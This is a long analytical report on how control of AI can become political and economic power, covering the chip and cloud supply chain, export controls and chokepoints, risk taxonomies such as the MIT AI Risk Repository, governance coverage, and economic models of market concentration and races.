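# Political influence and competitive advantage from AI: the geopolitical and strategic risks

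## How control of AI can become political and economic power

Political influence and competitive advantage from artificial intelligence are risks that arise from who controls the technology. A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which researchers call frontier models, and even fewer design or make the specialised chips those models need. Such a company might set terms for a whole market or get the policies it wants from its own government. A government might use such companies on its territory to put pressure on other countries. In the worst case, one party gains a lead so large that nobody can challenge it. None of these steps automatically leads to the next, and much of the disagreement about these risks is over which steps actually happen.

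### Power, influence and resources

Many definitions of power go back to the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) defines it as the probability that a person dealing with others can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever the basis for that probability. A powerful actor can therefore still lose. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, the policy researchers Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition for AI with little change. They say an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist.

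Weber distinguished economic power from authority, which exists where one side obeys the other's orders because they are orders. A monopolist can dictate the terms on which it trades, and a big bank may be able to push smaller banks into a cartel, but he counted neither as authority, though he admitted that the transitions are gradual. Similarly, an AI company can have a great deal of market dominance and very little political influence. Market dominance here means a share of a market large enough to set prices or terms without losing most customers, and political influence means the ability to change what a government or an electorate decides. Strategic risk means the chance that a lead in AI, or the rivalry over one, brings states or firms into races, coercion or lasting domination.

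Having a resource is also different from succeeding with it. The political scientist Robert Dahl divided power into components that reflect this distinction in 1957, and *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to the AI industry. An actor's *bases* are its resources, such as money, data or chips, which have no effect by themselves. Its *means* are what it does with them. The *scope* is the set of the other party's actions that the actor can affect, and the *degree* is how much it changes the probability of each. Further dimensions cover how many others are subject to the power and what each side loses in the attempt.

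Suppose a developer (a company that trains frontier models) wants a legislature to reject a bill. Its cash and expertise are the bases of its power, its lobbyists and donations are the means, and the vote is within the scope. If the bill had a 60 per cent chance of failing without the developer's campaign and a 70 per cent chance after it, the degree of power is ten percentage points, however much the campaign cost. That change is harder to measure than the spending, which is why Kim and colleagues repeat an old warning against reducing power to resources. Critics of Dahl added that an actor can also keep a question from ever coming to a vote, or shape what people want in the first place, and a tally of votes would show neither.

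### The AI supply chain

The resources in question sit along a chain of suppliers, and the number of suppliers differs greatly from one stage to the next.

The AI supply chain begins with chip design. The American company Nvidia sells most of the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Stead and Hobbs put its share of the market at 83 per cent by value in early 2026. AMD, Intel and some Chinese firms compete with it, and the largest technology companies are building their own hardware, but almost everyone further along the chain still depends on Nvidia.

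Nvidia in turn depends on other companies to manufacture the chips it designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Chip makers themselves need specialised materials and equipment, according to the OECD (2025), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The supply of some of these inputs is also concentrated. China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earth minerals, the national security site Just Security (2026) reports.

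The finished chips go into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and they rent much of it out over the internet as cloud computing. Developers without their own data centres have to rent, and leaving a provider is expensive. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), by two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, lists fees for moving data out and restrictive proprietary software among the reasons customers stay.

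At the next stage, developers train models on this computing power and large amounts of data. Gambacorta and Shreeti counted over 300 models on the market, but only a handful of firms produced them, led at the time by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The last stage is the many applications, from chatbots to financial forecasting tools. The businesses and public bodies that use them depend on every earlier stage. Some companies span several stages. Google, for instance, designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and sells applications, and it can use its strength in one business to help another.

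### From a technical lead to market dominance

A technical lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of others, usually measured in months. It turns into market dominance when customers adopt the leader's product and then find it hard to switch. Nvidia, for example, built its graphics processors for video games, but their ability to do many calculations at once also suited AI. Nvidia bundled them with CUDA, its software platform for programming them, and CUDA became the industry standard. A rival now needs both a good chip and a way to persuade customers to give up tools they already know.

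The step fails if competitors catch up before customers are locked in, which is a real possibility for models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained a model for much less than OpenAI had spent on its earlier GPT-4. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also narrows gaps. So do open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Gambacorta and Shreeti call the model stage "more contestable" than the hardware and cloud stages for similar reasons, but note that economies of scale and user inertia favour the leaders.

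A company that dominates one stage of the AI supply chain can also use contracts to extend its dominance to another. The two economists wrote in 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI required OpenAI to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively. The OECD warns that such exclusive terms may deny rivals computing power or a route to customers.

### From dominance to influence over one's own government

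A dominant firm can try to influence its government by paying for lobbyists and election campaigns and by supplying expertise that officials lack. If ministries and armed forces come to rely on its systems, it can also bargain over the terms. If many citizens get their information through its products, it may be able to affect what they believe.

A case from 2025 shows the simplest way that control of AI can become political power. Phenomenal World (2025), a magazine of political economy, reported that it took personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to convince the American president to drop a ban on chip exports to China. Huang argued that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none. Security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration wrote to the commerce secretary in protest, without success. It is hard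 to say how much Huang influenced the decision, because some China hawks assumed that the president was making a concession ahead of trade talks, in which case he might have dropped the ban without Huang's lobbying.

Dominance can also lead governments to regulate a firm. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment messages between banks. It refused to admit France's post office, which wanted to join for its banking business. According to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network. SWIFT's market position had drawn the Commission's scrutiny but gave the cooperative no way to stop it. The ruling also brought in more members, which made SWIFT even harder to avoid.

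### From control over firms to leverage over other states

A government can also pressure a firm to act in ways that affect a third country. Farrell and Newman's standard account of how this works begins with the structure of networks.

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or servers, and the ties between them. The ties become concentrated because newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections, many services grow more useful as more people join, and the operators of the busiest nodes learn most from the traffic. In time a few hubs carry most of the exchange, and no single user can leave without serious loss. Businesses build such networks for efficiency and profit, not for political ends, but the government with jurisdiction over a hub can subpoena its operator.

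Such a government can read what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few central observers could watch everyone else. It can also have the hub shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect. More generally, a chokepoint is a point in a supply chain that others cannot easily avoid. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, sums up the idea as exploiting one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

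SWIFT illustrates both effects. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. Throughout the 1990s it turned down official requests for its data. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia, and the Treasury secretly used the data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, after the United States threatened sanctions and the European Union imposed a ban, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Iran made reconnecting them a priority in the talks over its nuclear programme, and the eventual agreement included it.

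Besides hosting a hub, a state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub to act. The European Union hosted SWIFT's headquarters, but it had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it acted only when its members agreed unanimously and Washington pressed it to. The United States collected foreigners' data from internet companies on a huge scale, but it had few legal tools for making those companies cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better.

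Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet, so applying their theory to frontier AI is an analogy, though a fairly close one. Advanced AI chips work as a chokepoint, and the United States has restricted their export. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has something like both of the effects in their theory, because it can record what foreign users type and close their accounts. It can do neither when people run their own downloaded copies of an open-weight model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, an episode that the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026) treats as dependence turned into leverage.

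The same paper discusses China's export controls on rare earths alongside the American order. In 2025 China extended them to processing technology and equipment, and required licences even for goods made abroad with traces of Chinese material. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), Farrell therefore argues that the United States now has to deal with chokepoints that other powers control.

This kind of leverage can fail in several ways. There may be no hub to control. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has too many sellers for any one state to control the market. The target may also endure the damage and carry on. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which covers the lessons of Cold War export controls, acknowledges that scholars have long doubted that economic sanctions work. Or the target may try to become less dependent. When Washington moved to cut the Chinese telecoms firm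 ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chip makers. But leaving is difficult because, as the Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* explains, a country needs to take part in the shared technological economy to stay competitive, even though doing so makes it vulnerable.

Huang wanted to keep China dependent on the chips, while his critics wanted to cut off China's supply while losing it would still hurt. But dependence gives a government leverage only if it can credibly threaten to stop the sales. A company that earns a lot from those sales has a strong reason to lobby against stopping them, so its political influence at home can weaken the government's leverage over other countries.

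### From leads and leverage to races, coercion or lasting domination

States respond to a rival's advantage, and the response can be worse for everyone than the advantage was. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly over the communications infrastructure of international trade, and it drew up plans to use this against its enemies' economies. British control of the submarine cables, a chokepoint, set off a small technology race when Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. The disconnection of Iran's banks was partly successful coercion, since it gave the states negotiating with Iran something to trade in the nuclear talks.

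Nobody has yet used AI to gain lasting domination, so the case for worrying about it rests on argument. Stead and Hobbs define the extreme version as one in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They give two reasons for expecting entrenchment. Rulers have always needed officers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, but AI systems might do those jobs instead. A country or company whose lead in AI helps it get further ahead might also escape the challenges from rivals that have often brought down leaders before. Writers on AI strategy use the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses.

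Control of AI can also fail to become political or economic power. The political scientist Joseph Nye argues that states whose economies and information systems are entangled hesitate to attack one another because they would damage themselves. He and Robert Keohane also expected lopsided networks to even out over time. Farrell and Newman reply that finance and the internet became more centralised instead. If Keohane and Nye are right about AI, leads should be temporary and races may be the main danger. Domination is easier to imagine if Farrell and Newman are right, though even they think that a state that overuses its control of network hubs will drive others to build alternatives.

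### What each kind of evidence can test

Market data provide direct evidence on whether technical leads in AI become market dominance, but they don't measure political influence. Economists can use market shares, prices and the gaps between models to check whether the leaders are pulling away or losing ground.

Records of lobbying and election spending come closer, but in Dahl's terms they cover only the bases and means of power. To measure the degree of power, a researcher has to estimate what the government would have done without the money. Experiments on persuasion address this problem by randomly assigning some people to talk with an AI system and comparing them with people who did not. However, these experiments measure individuals' opinions under controlled conditions rather than election results.

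Case reports are the main evidence for leverage between states. One well-documented cut-off proves that a government can order one and that a firm will comply. It is harder to establish whether the cut-off made the target change its policy, and a few cases cannot show how often that happens.

Researchers have less to observe when they study AI races and lasting domination. They can use formal models to work out what rival firms or states would do under stated assumptions, for example whether competition would push them to neglect safety, but the assumptions need independent support. Strategic arguments can cover situations that have never occurred, but readers can test them only by looking for the premise on which the conclusion most depends. Surveys of experts record what informed people expect, and strategy games record how they behave in a simulated situation. Such expectations may be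 the best guide available to events without precedent, but they don't establish what would happen.

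## How risk taxonomies classify this risk

A risk taxonomy sorts possible harms into named categories. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers collect risks that others have identified, group them, and look for gaps. Developers and regulators can use the result to check which dangers a safety plan or law leaves out. A taxonomy can also clear up confusion over terms. One person worried about an "AI race" may mean companies that rush products to market, while another means armies that automate their weapons.

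Risk taxonomies have no standard category for political influence and competitive advantage. Most have one heading for the concentration of power, another for the rivalry over it, and several more for the political consequences, so a reader who looks up only one will miss much of the subject.

### How researchers built the MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database that combines dozens of earlier taxonomies. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). They searched an index of academic literature and seven preprint servers for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. The search, reference lists and expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned to put likely candidates first, and stopped once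 50 records in a row were irrelevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations brought the total to 74. The most recent additions, announced in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (December 2025), were nine frameworks with about 200 risk categories.

The team extracted 1,725 risks from the 74 documents, keeping the original wording. To sort them by type of harm, it started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by researchers at Google DeepMind, tried to fit the risks into it, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated the process. Competitive dynamics was among the most common subjects missing from the 2022 taxonomy, so the team added a category for it. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains, which cover 87 per cent of the risks. Some of the remaining descriptions were too vague to classify. Slattery and colleagues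 give "damage to political and economic institutions", which is close to the subject of this report, as an example of a phrase too broad for their causal coding.

A second, separate taxonomy classifies risks by cause. It records whether the source document attributes the harm to a human or an AI system, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines intentional harm as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Each of the three categories also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

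Two of the team's rules affect how much the repository can include about this risk. The search excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a work devoted to power concentration, such as Stead and Hobbs's, would not qualify. When a risk fit several subdomains, a single coder assigned it to the one that seemed most relevant, consulting the rest of the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

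### Power centralization and competitive dynamics

The repository divides the subject between two subdomains of its socioeconomic and environmental domain. Subdomain 6.1, "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", covers the AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful systems, and the greater inequality that results. According to the longer description in the paper's supplement, the cost of building advanced AI may leave the best systems, and the political advantages they bring, to a few companies or governments. The description also covers censorship, surveillance and the possibility of a totalitarian regime that would be very hard to dismantle.

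Subdomain 6.4, "Competitive dynamics", covers developers or states that race to build and use AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Examples in the supplement include companies that cut corners on safety to stay ahead and states that let AI conduct cyberattacks or control drone swarms.

Of the 74 documents, 41 per cent mention a risk that belongs in 6.1 (power centralization) and 21 per cent mention one that belongs in 6.4 (competitive dynamics), compared with 63 per cent that mention unfair discrimination. The two subdomains make up only 4 per cent and 1 per cent of all the coded risks. A listing drawn from the public database shows 46 records under power centralization and 18 under competitive dynamics. These counts are approximate, since the published percentage implies closer to 60 records for power centralization.

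The source documents disagree about intent. Of the 46 records on power centralization, 15 present it as intentional and 17 as unintentional, while 14 are unclear or mixed. Of the 18 records on competitive dynamics, seven are coded as intentional, eight as unintentional and three as unclear or mixed. The distinction matters because the appropriate remedy depends on the cause. If someone creates a monopoly deliberately, a regulator can look for the people responsible and stop them, but if it results from the high fixed costs of chips and data centres, nobody has done anything wrong and the regulator has to change the economics.

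Political influence also appears outside these two subdomains. Subdomain 4.1 includes AI-generated propaganda, surveillance and censorship meant to manipulate politics. Subdomain 6.5 covers governance failure, including the difficulty regulators have when companies know far more about the technology. A firm's successful lobbying for a weak law could belong in 6.5 or under power centralization, but neither short definition mentions lobbying.

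### Is competition a harm or a cause of harms?

The repository's domain taxonomy is meant to classify harms, while its causal taxonomy covers causes. Competitive dynamics fits this division poorly because its definition depends on a race making the release of unsafe systems more likely. If those systems worked well, the race would have harmed nobody. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that market competition can benefit consumers, which nobody would say of most other entries in the database.

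*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists systemic risks separately from their sources. Based on a review of 86 academic papers, it identifies 13 categories of systemic risk, meaning large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. The "Power" category covers the concentration of military, economic or political power in whoever controls AI, and the "Security" category covers cyber warfare, arms races and geopolitical instability. Most of the competitive mechanisms are among the 50 sources of risk: dangerous development races, geopolitical competition for superiority, winner-take-all dynamics, and dependency on particular providers.

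Uuk and colleagues list sources of risk separately from risks, but even this does not fully separate causes from harms, because they count a development race as a source and an arms race as part of a risk. The repository then undoes much of the separation by recording their sources as risks. Four of its 18 records on competitive dynamics come from their paper, and the most common heading among the 18 is the title of their list of sources.

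A 2024 model by Clare, which Arda summarises, divides AI development into training, deployment and spread through society. In this model, competition worsens other risks by making harm more likely at every stage. This seems the most accurate description of how races do damage. A list of final harms alone would show an accident, a cyberattack and a war as unrelated events, and would leave out the competitive pressure that may have contributed to all three. That is a good practical reason to include competition in a taxonomy, as long as it isn't counted as an additional harm alongside those it causes.

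Power concentration is more plausibly a harm in itself. People who can no longer remove or resist their rulers have lost something even if those rulers treat them well. Concentration can also cause other harms, since whoever holds the power may abuse it. Remedies for concentration and for racing can conflict, because breaking up a dominant firm may add competitors to a race. This possibility is examined more closely in formal models.

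### Geopolitical categories

Arda's own taxonomy concentrates on politics. It contains 12 risks in four groups, one of which, "Geopolitical Pressures", consists of an AI arms race, autonomous weapons and a "technopolar" world, a term from the head of the consultancy Eurasia Group for an order in which technology companies act as geopolitical powers alongside states. Arda admits that a technopolar world seems more distant than the other risks. Surveillance and censorship are in a different group, along with the loss of trust. The main economic entry concerns jobs. Market dominance has no entry of its own, so the taxonomy describes companies that rival states without explaining how they became so powerful.

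Arda also notes that writers disagree about whether "arms race" is the right term. Several prefer "security dilemma", a situation in which each state arms itself to be safe but makes the others feel less safe. AI makes the dilemma harder because states can't tell how their rivals will use it or how powerful the resulting weapons will be. In this view, conflict can grow even if no government wants to dominate the others.

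*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six kinds of catastrophe by properties such as whether anyone intends the harm, whether it spreads to outsiders, and whether it develops along a simple causal chain. Another property is what Chin calls order. Mass unemployment from automation would be a first-order effect of AI, and political breakdown in response would be a second-order effect. Geopolitical risk is the only one of the six that Chin labels second-order, meaning that the danger comes from how states react to AI, even if the technology itself works well.

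In Chin's example, a race to develop AI raises tension between states until an incident, which could be almost anything, sets off a war. The historical comparison is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other directly but their rivalry made wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan larger. Chin classes the risk as unintentional, which is right for the war but less so for the race, since governments enter the race on purpose. Because the hazard is a tense relationship between states, testing a model's capabilities would not reveal it. Chin therefore expects diplomacy to reduce the risk more than changes in how developers build AI would.

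Elsewhere in the same paper, Chin mentions domination, in the form of AI-enabled surveillance that could support an authoritarian regime. Chin relates this risk to that of chemical and biological weapons because in both cases somebody deliberately uses a capable system to do harm. This scheme, too, therefore classifies the race for power separately from what the winner might do with that power.

### Structural risk

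Structural risk is the most useful concept for describing what these categories have in common. The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced it to the debate on AI in their 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Writers had mostly divided the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its designers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both ideas direct attention to the last step before the harm. A technology can also change people's incentives so that they make dangerous choices, even though it works and nobody means any harm.

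Railways before the First World War are a common illustration. Some historians argue that the mobilisation timetables that railways made possible left governments little time to negotiate in the summer of 1914. The trains ran as their engineers intended, and moving troops was an ordinary use of them, so safety inspections of locomotives would not have found the problem.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how AI might change the environment in which people and states make decisions, for example by making a country believe that it has to strike first. They also ask how the existing environment affects the way people build AI, as when a developer shortens its safety tests because of competition. Power concentration falls mostly under the first question, while races fall under both.

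Later writers have used the term slightly differently. Chin notes that people often call risks structural when they develop through feedback loops and cascading failures, such as when a small disruption brings down a highly optimised supply chain. This definition is about how events lead to harm, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe's is about incentives. A monopoly that grows steadily through ordinary sales would be structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, even without a sudden cascade.

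The main weakness of structural risk as a concept is its breadth. Incentives contribute to nearly every harm, so calling a risk structural does not narrow down who should act. The concept is most helpful when investigators use it to ask what would have happened with different people in the same position. If another firm facing the same rivals would also have cut its tests, punishing the first firm will not solve much.

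### What official lists include

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough that it could include power concentration. The definition quoted by Uuk and colleagues covers foreseeable harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm results from the advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread widely. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages) also mentions democratic processes and economic security.

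The Code of Practice that helps developers comply with the Act specifies a narrower set of risks. According to Chin, it lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation might cover a model that misleads voters, but none of the four covers a company's market dominance or a race between states. The Code also gives criteria for selecting risks, including significant impact and harm that is hard to reverse. Entrenched power could meet both, but a developer would have to argue that it poses this risk itself.

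Companies' safety frameworks have much the same emphasis. Chin reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found agreement on threats from weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Developers can test a model for the capabilities behind all these threats, but testing it cannot measure its owner's influence over a government.

The International AI Safety Report is written for governments by a large group of experts. Its 2025 edition had sections on the gap between countries in AI research and on market concentration and single points of failure, meaning that a fault in one dominant model could disrupt many sectors at once. The 2026 edition limits its chapter on systemic risks to labour markets and human autonomy, and it no longer has a separate section on market concentration. This change reflects an editorial decision about scope rather than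 a finding that concentration has declined.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, distinguishes risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use. Chin's summary lists problems with models, data and AI systems as inherent risks, and cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks as risks in use. The 2024 edition includes supply-chain security among the inherent risks of AI systems, and warns that some countries may use technology barriers and export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. The repository has one record from this framework under competitive dynamics, coded as intentional and pre-deployment, which fits that warning.

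American officials regard export controls as protection for a technical lead, while the Chinese document lists them as a safety risk, and both descriptions can be sincere. A taxonomy's categories depend partly on its authors' position in the supply chain, and a country that controls a chokepoint has less reason to list it as a danger.

### One exclusive sale under five schemes

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of every competitor and sells a single government access to its best model. That government uses the model to watch its opponents and break into foreign networks. Other states respond by speeding up their own AI programmes and shortening safety tests. Each of these steps resembles something the taxonomies discuss.

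| Scheme | The exclusive sale | The government's use of the model | The response of other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Power centralization | Surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks | Competitive dynamics |
| Uuk and colleagues | Power, with winner-take-all dynamics as a source | Fundamental rights; Security | Security, with development races and geopolitical competition as sources |
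| Arda | Technopolar world, loosely | Surveillance; cyberattacks | AI arms race |
| Chin | No clear place | Cyber offence; surveillance, as a relative of weapons risk | Geopolitical risk, if it could lead to war |
| EU Code of Practice | None of the four listed risks | Cyber offence | None of the four listed risks |

The government's use of the model is the easiest part to classify, because it is recognisably harmful, and the sale is the hardest. Slattery and colleagues' causal taxonomy would attribute the sale to humans and place it after deployment. They count a model as deployed once anyone other than its developers is using it, so this one qualifies even though the public has no access. Intent is less clear, because the developer means to make the sale but may care only about the revenue, without considering the power its customer gains.

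Arda's term "technopolar world" fits this risk only loosely, because it suggests companies that escape states' control. A developer that decides which country gets its model is acting as a geopolitical power, but it is also strengthening a state. Chin's geopolitical category applies only when rivalry threatens to end in a catastrophe, which for Chin means something on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's political order.

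Under the EU AI Act, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach. A model with one customer has very little reach, so on that measure the exclusive sale looks safer than a general release, even though exclusivity is what gives the buyer its advantage. The Act's definition of systemic risk might still apply because of the model's capabilities or its effects on public security, but wide distribution, the usual warning sign, would be missing. Arda adds that the Act exempts systems designed exclusively for military purposes, which could remove the case from its scope if the buyer were an army.

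None of the five schemes accounts for the length of the lead. A six-month lead could be decisive if the buyer can do lasting damage in that time, or nearly worthless if competitors catch up before the buyer's officials have learned to use the model. The schemes also leave out whether the excluded countries could make do with the second-best model, which would largely determine how much the exclusive contract was worth.

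Peaceful coercion is also difficult to classify. For example, the government might offer an ally access to the model in return for a trade concession. This involves no surveillance, cyberattack or war, and the ally may sign willingly, but the government is using its control of AI as leverage over another state. The closest category is Uuk and colleagues' dependency on providers, but they describe it as a vulnerability caused by a lack of alternatives and do not mention a government exploiting it. The Chinese framework would cover an outright refusal of supply but has no obvious entry for this kind of bargain.

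### Counting the same risk twice

The hypothetical case fits up to four categories in a single taxonomy, so an analyst who counted each category as a separate risk could count one sale and its consequences as four risks. Slattery and colleagues avoid this within their database by assigning each extracted risk to one category, but this leaves a risk about both power and competition out of one of the two totals. Such decisions may partly explain why competitive dynamics accounts for a small share of the risks.

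The sources also overlap. The 74 documents include the 2021 and 2022 versions of the DeepMind taxonomy, and each contributes a record on power centralization. The International AI Safety Report and its interim version contribute two records each. Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy, which summarizes 86 papers and shares authors with the repository, contributes four. The 41 per cent of documents that mention power centralization are therefore not all the work of independent teams that investigated the question and reached the same answer.

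### How far governance documents cover power centralization

Few official documents about AI deal with the concentration of power. Researchers at MIT and at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a language model to rate how well more than 1,000 laws, proposals and standards cover the repository's subdomains. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) announced the results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that power centralization is among the five subdomains covered by the fewest documents, along with AI welfare, risks from interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human effort and environmental harm. Competitive dynamics is neither in this group nor among the best-covered subdomains, which are security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and transparency.

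The researchers suggest that legislators may prefer subjects for which legal or technical tools already exist. This is plausible because a law can require a developer to fix a security flaw or protect personal data, but it is much less clear what a law against too much influence would require.

The finding warrants caution because most of the documents come from the United States, and many are federal proposals that never became law. The language model also tended to overstate coverage, particularly in texts full of governance vocabulary. That error may have inflated the score for governance failure, but it is unlikely to explain a low score for power centralization. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a snapshot from 23 March 2026, describes the patterns as indicative while validation continues.

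The collection also includes only documents that address AI directly. It leaves out general competition law and campaign-finance law, although both may restrain a powerful AI company. The European Commission, for example, made SWIFT open its network without a special law on payment messages. Low coverage in AI documents is therefore weaker evidence of a legal gap than it first appears.

Franklin (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, which scored 21 governance instruments against 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and the instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. The scores are one person's judgements, but they do not depend on the MIT team's language model.

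### Why a taxonomy cannot show likelihood

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The academic taxonomies use the word more loosely and estimate neither. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture likelihood, severity or the interactions between risks. Uuk and colleagues list their categories alphabetically and take no position on whether any of them is plausible. Chin draws causal pathways but does not estimate how often events would follow them.

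How often a risk is mentioned does not show how likely it is to cause harm. Power centralization appears in about twice as many documents as competitive dynamics, but authors repeat familiar risks, and the repository's search rules favour broad surveys over specialised work. Competition may also get fewer mentions because some authors treat it as the background to every other risk and don't list it separately.

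Even a perfect classification would not settle the main disagreements about this risk. Someone who thinks technical leads in AI are short-lived and someone who expects permanent domination can both put their view under "Power". Deciding between them requires evidence about how long leads last and what their holders can do with them. Delphi surveys do estimate likelihood, by asking experts to rate such categories over several rounds.

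## Formal models of market concentration and of races

If only one or two companies can afford to train frontier AI models, a technical lead is more likely to become market dominance, but if many can, they may race one another and neglect safety. Economists study both possibilities with formal models, and most disagreement about these models is over whether their assumptions fit the AI industry.

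### Why training costs favour large developers

Training is a fixed cost, which a developer pays once however many customers the model later has. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, when spending on the largest models was roughly tripling every year. Serving one more customer is cheap by comparison. When the paper was written, OpenAI charged a dollar for about 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to what the computing cost. The developer with the most users can spread its training costs over the most sales, so it can undercut a smaller rival whose model is just as good.

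Economists speak of economies of scope when one product serves many markets. The same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so the developer of a general-purpose model recovers its training costs from many industries. A company that built a model for a single industry would have to recover them all from that industry. Adapting an existing model to a new use costs much less than the original training.

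Feedback from users may widen a lead further. Developers can train the next model on conversations with customers, and a better model attracts more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop using the ratio of how strongly new data improve a model to how quickly old data lose their value. Above a critical ratio, the market tips towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. The paper predicts that the industry will exceed that ratio as developers rely more on human feedback and machine-generated data.

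Korinek and Vipra doubt that user data matter so much, because most gains in quality have come from other sources. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that a lagging firm can have the advantage if the returns to extra data diminish fast enough. If a developer with few users kept pace with one that had hundreds of millions, that would be evidence against the tipping argument. Elon Musk's xAI came close when its model reached third place on a popular ranking within 17 months of the company's founding, although xAI could draw on data from Musk's social network.

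Another kind of feedback comes from using models to build their successors, which doesn't require customers. A developer whose internal models are better at programming can build the next generation faster. If progress doesn't get much harder as models improve, the leader's advantage grows, even over rivals with just as many users.

A ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when somebody else signs up, so frontier models lack one of the forces that produced dominant social networks. But users of both are reluctant to switch. A flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for a second AI service, and a business that has built its software around one model must retest it before switching to another.

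Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of the supply chain, makes exclusive contracts such as OpenAI's with Microsoft riskier. Korinek and Vipra pointed out that Microsoft was also developing its own models, so it could use its control of the cloud against OpenAI. Integration can also lower prices, because separate companies each add a profit margin, while an integrated company adds only one.

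### How many developers can a market support?

Under free entry, any company may join a market, and companies keep joining as long as they expect to recover their costs. Suppose developers together earn an operating profit of $40 billion from one generation of models (revenue minus the cost of running the models, but not the cost of training them). They share this profit equally, and each has to spend $8 billion on training. Five developers can survive, because each earns $8 billion and breaks even. If a sixth joined, each would earn about $6.7 billion, which would not cover its training costs.

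If the training cost then rises to $40 billion while the operating profit doubles to $80 billion, only two of the five developers can survive, even though the market is twice as valuable. If the profit had risen to $200 billion, all five could have survived. In general, the largest possible number of survivors is the operating profit divided by the training cost, rounded down, so the outcome depends on which grows faster. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would, but they suspected that rising costs had already pushed the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai into deals with larger companies in 2024.

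The example assumes that total profit stays the same however many firms share it, which is rarely true. If two developers sell nearly identical models, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, and the price falls until it barely covers the cost of running the model. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 was close to it. If it cut total profit from $80 billion to $30 billion, the two developers would earn $15 billion each, far less than the $40 billion each spent on training. They may carry on anyway, hoping to outlast each other and then raise prices, as many digital platforms did after years of losses, so low prices today are weak evidence that a market will stay competitive.

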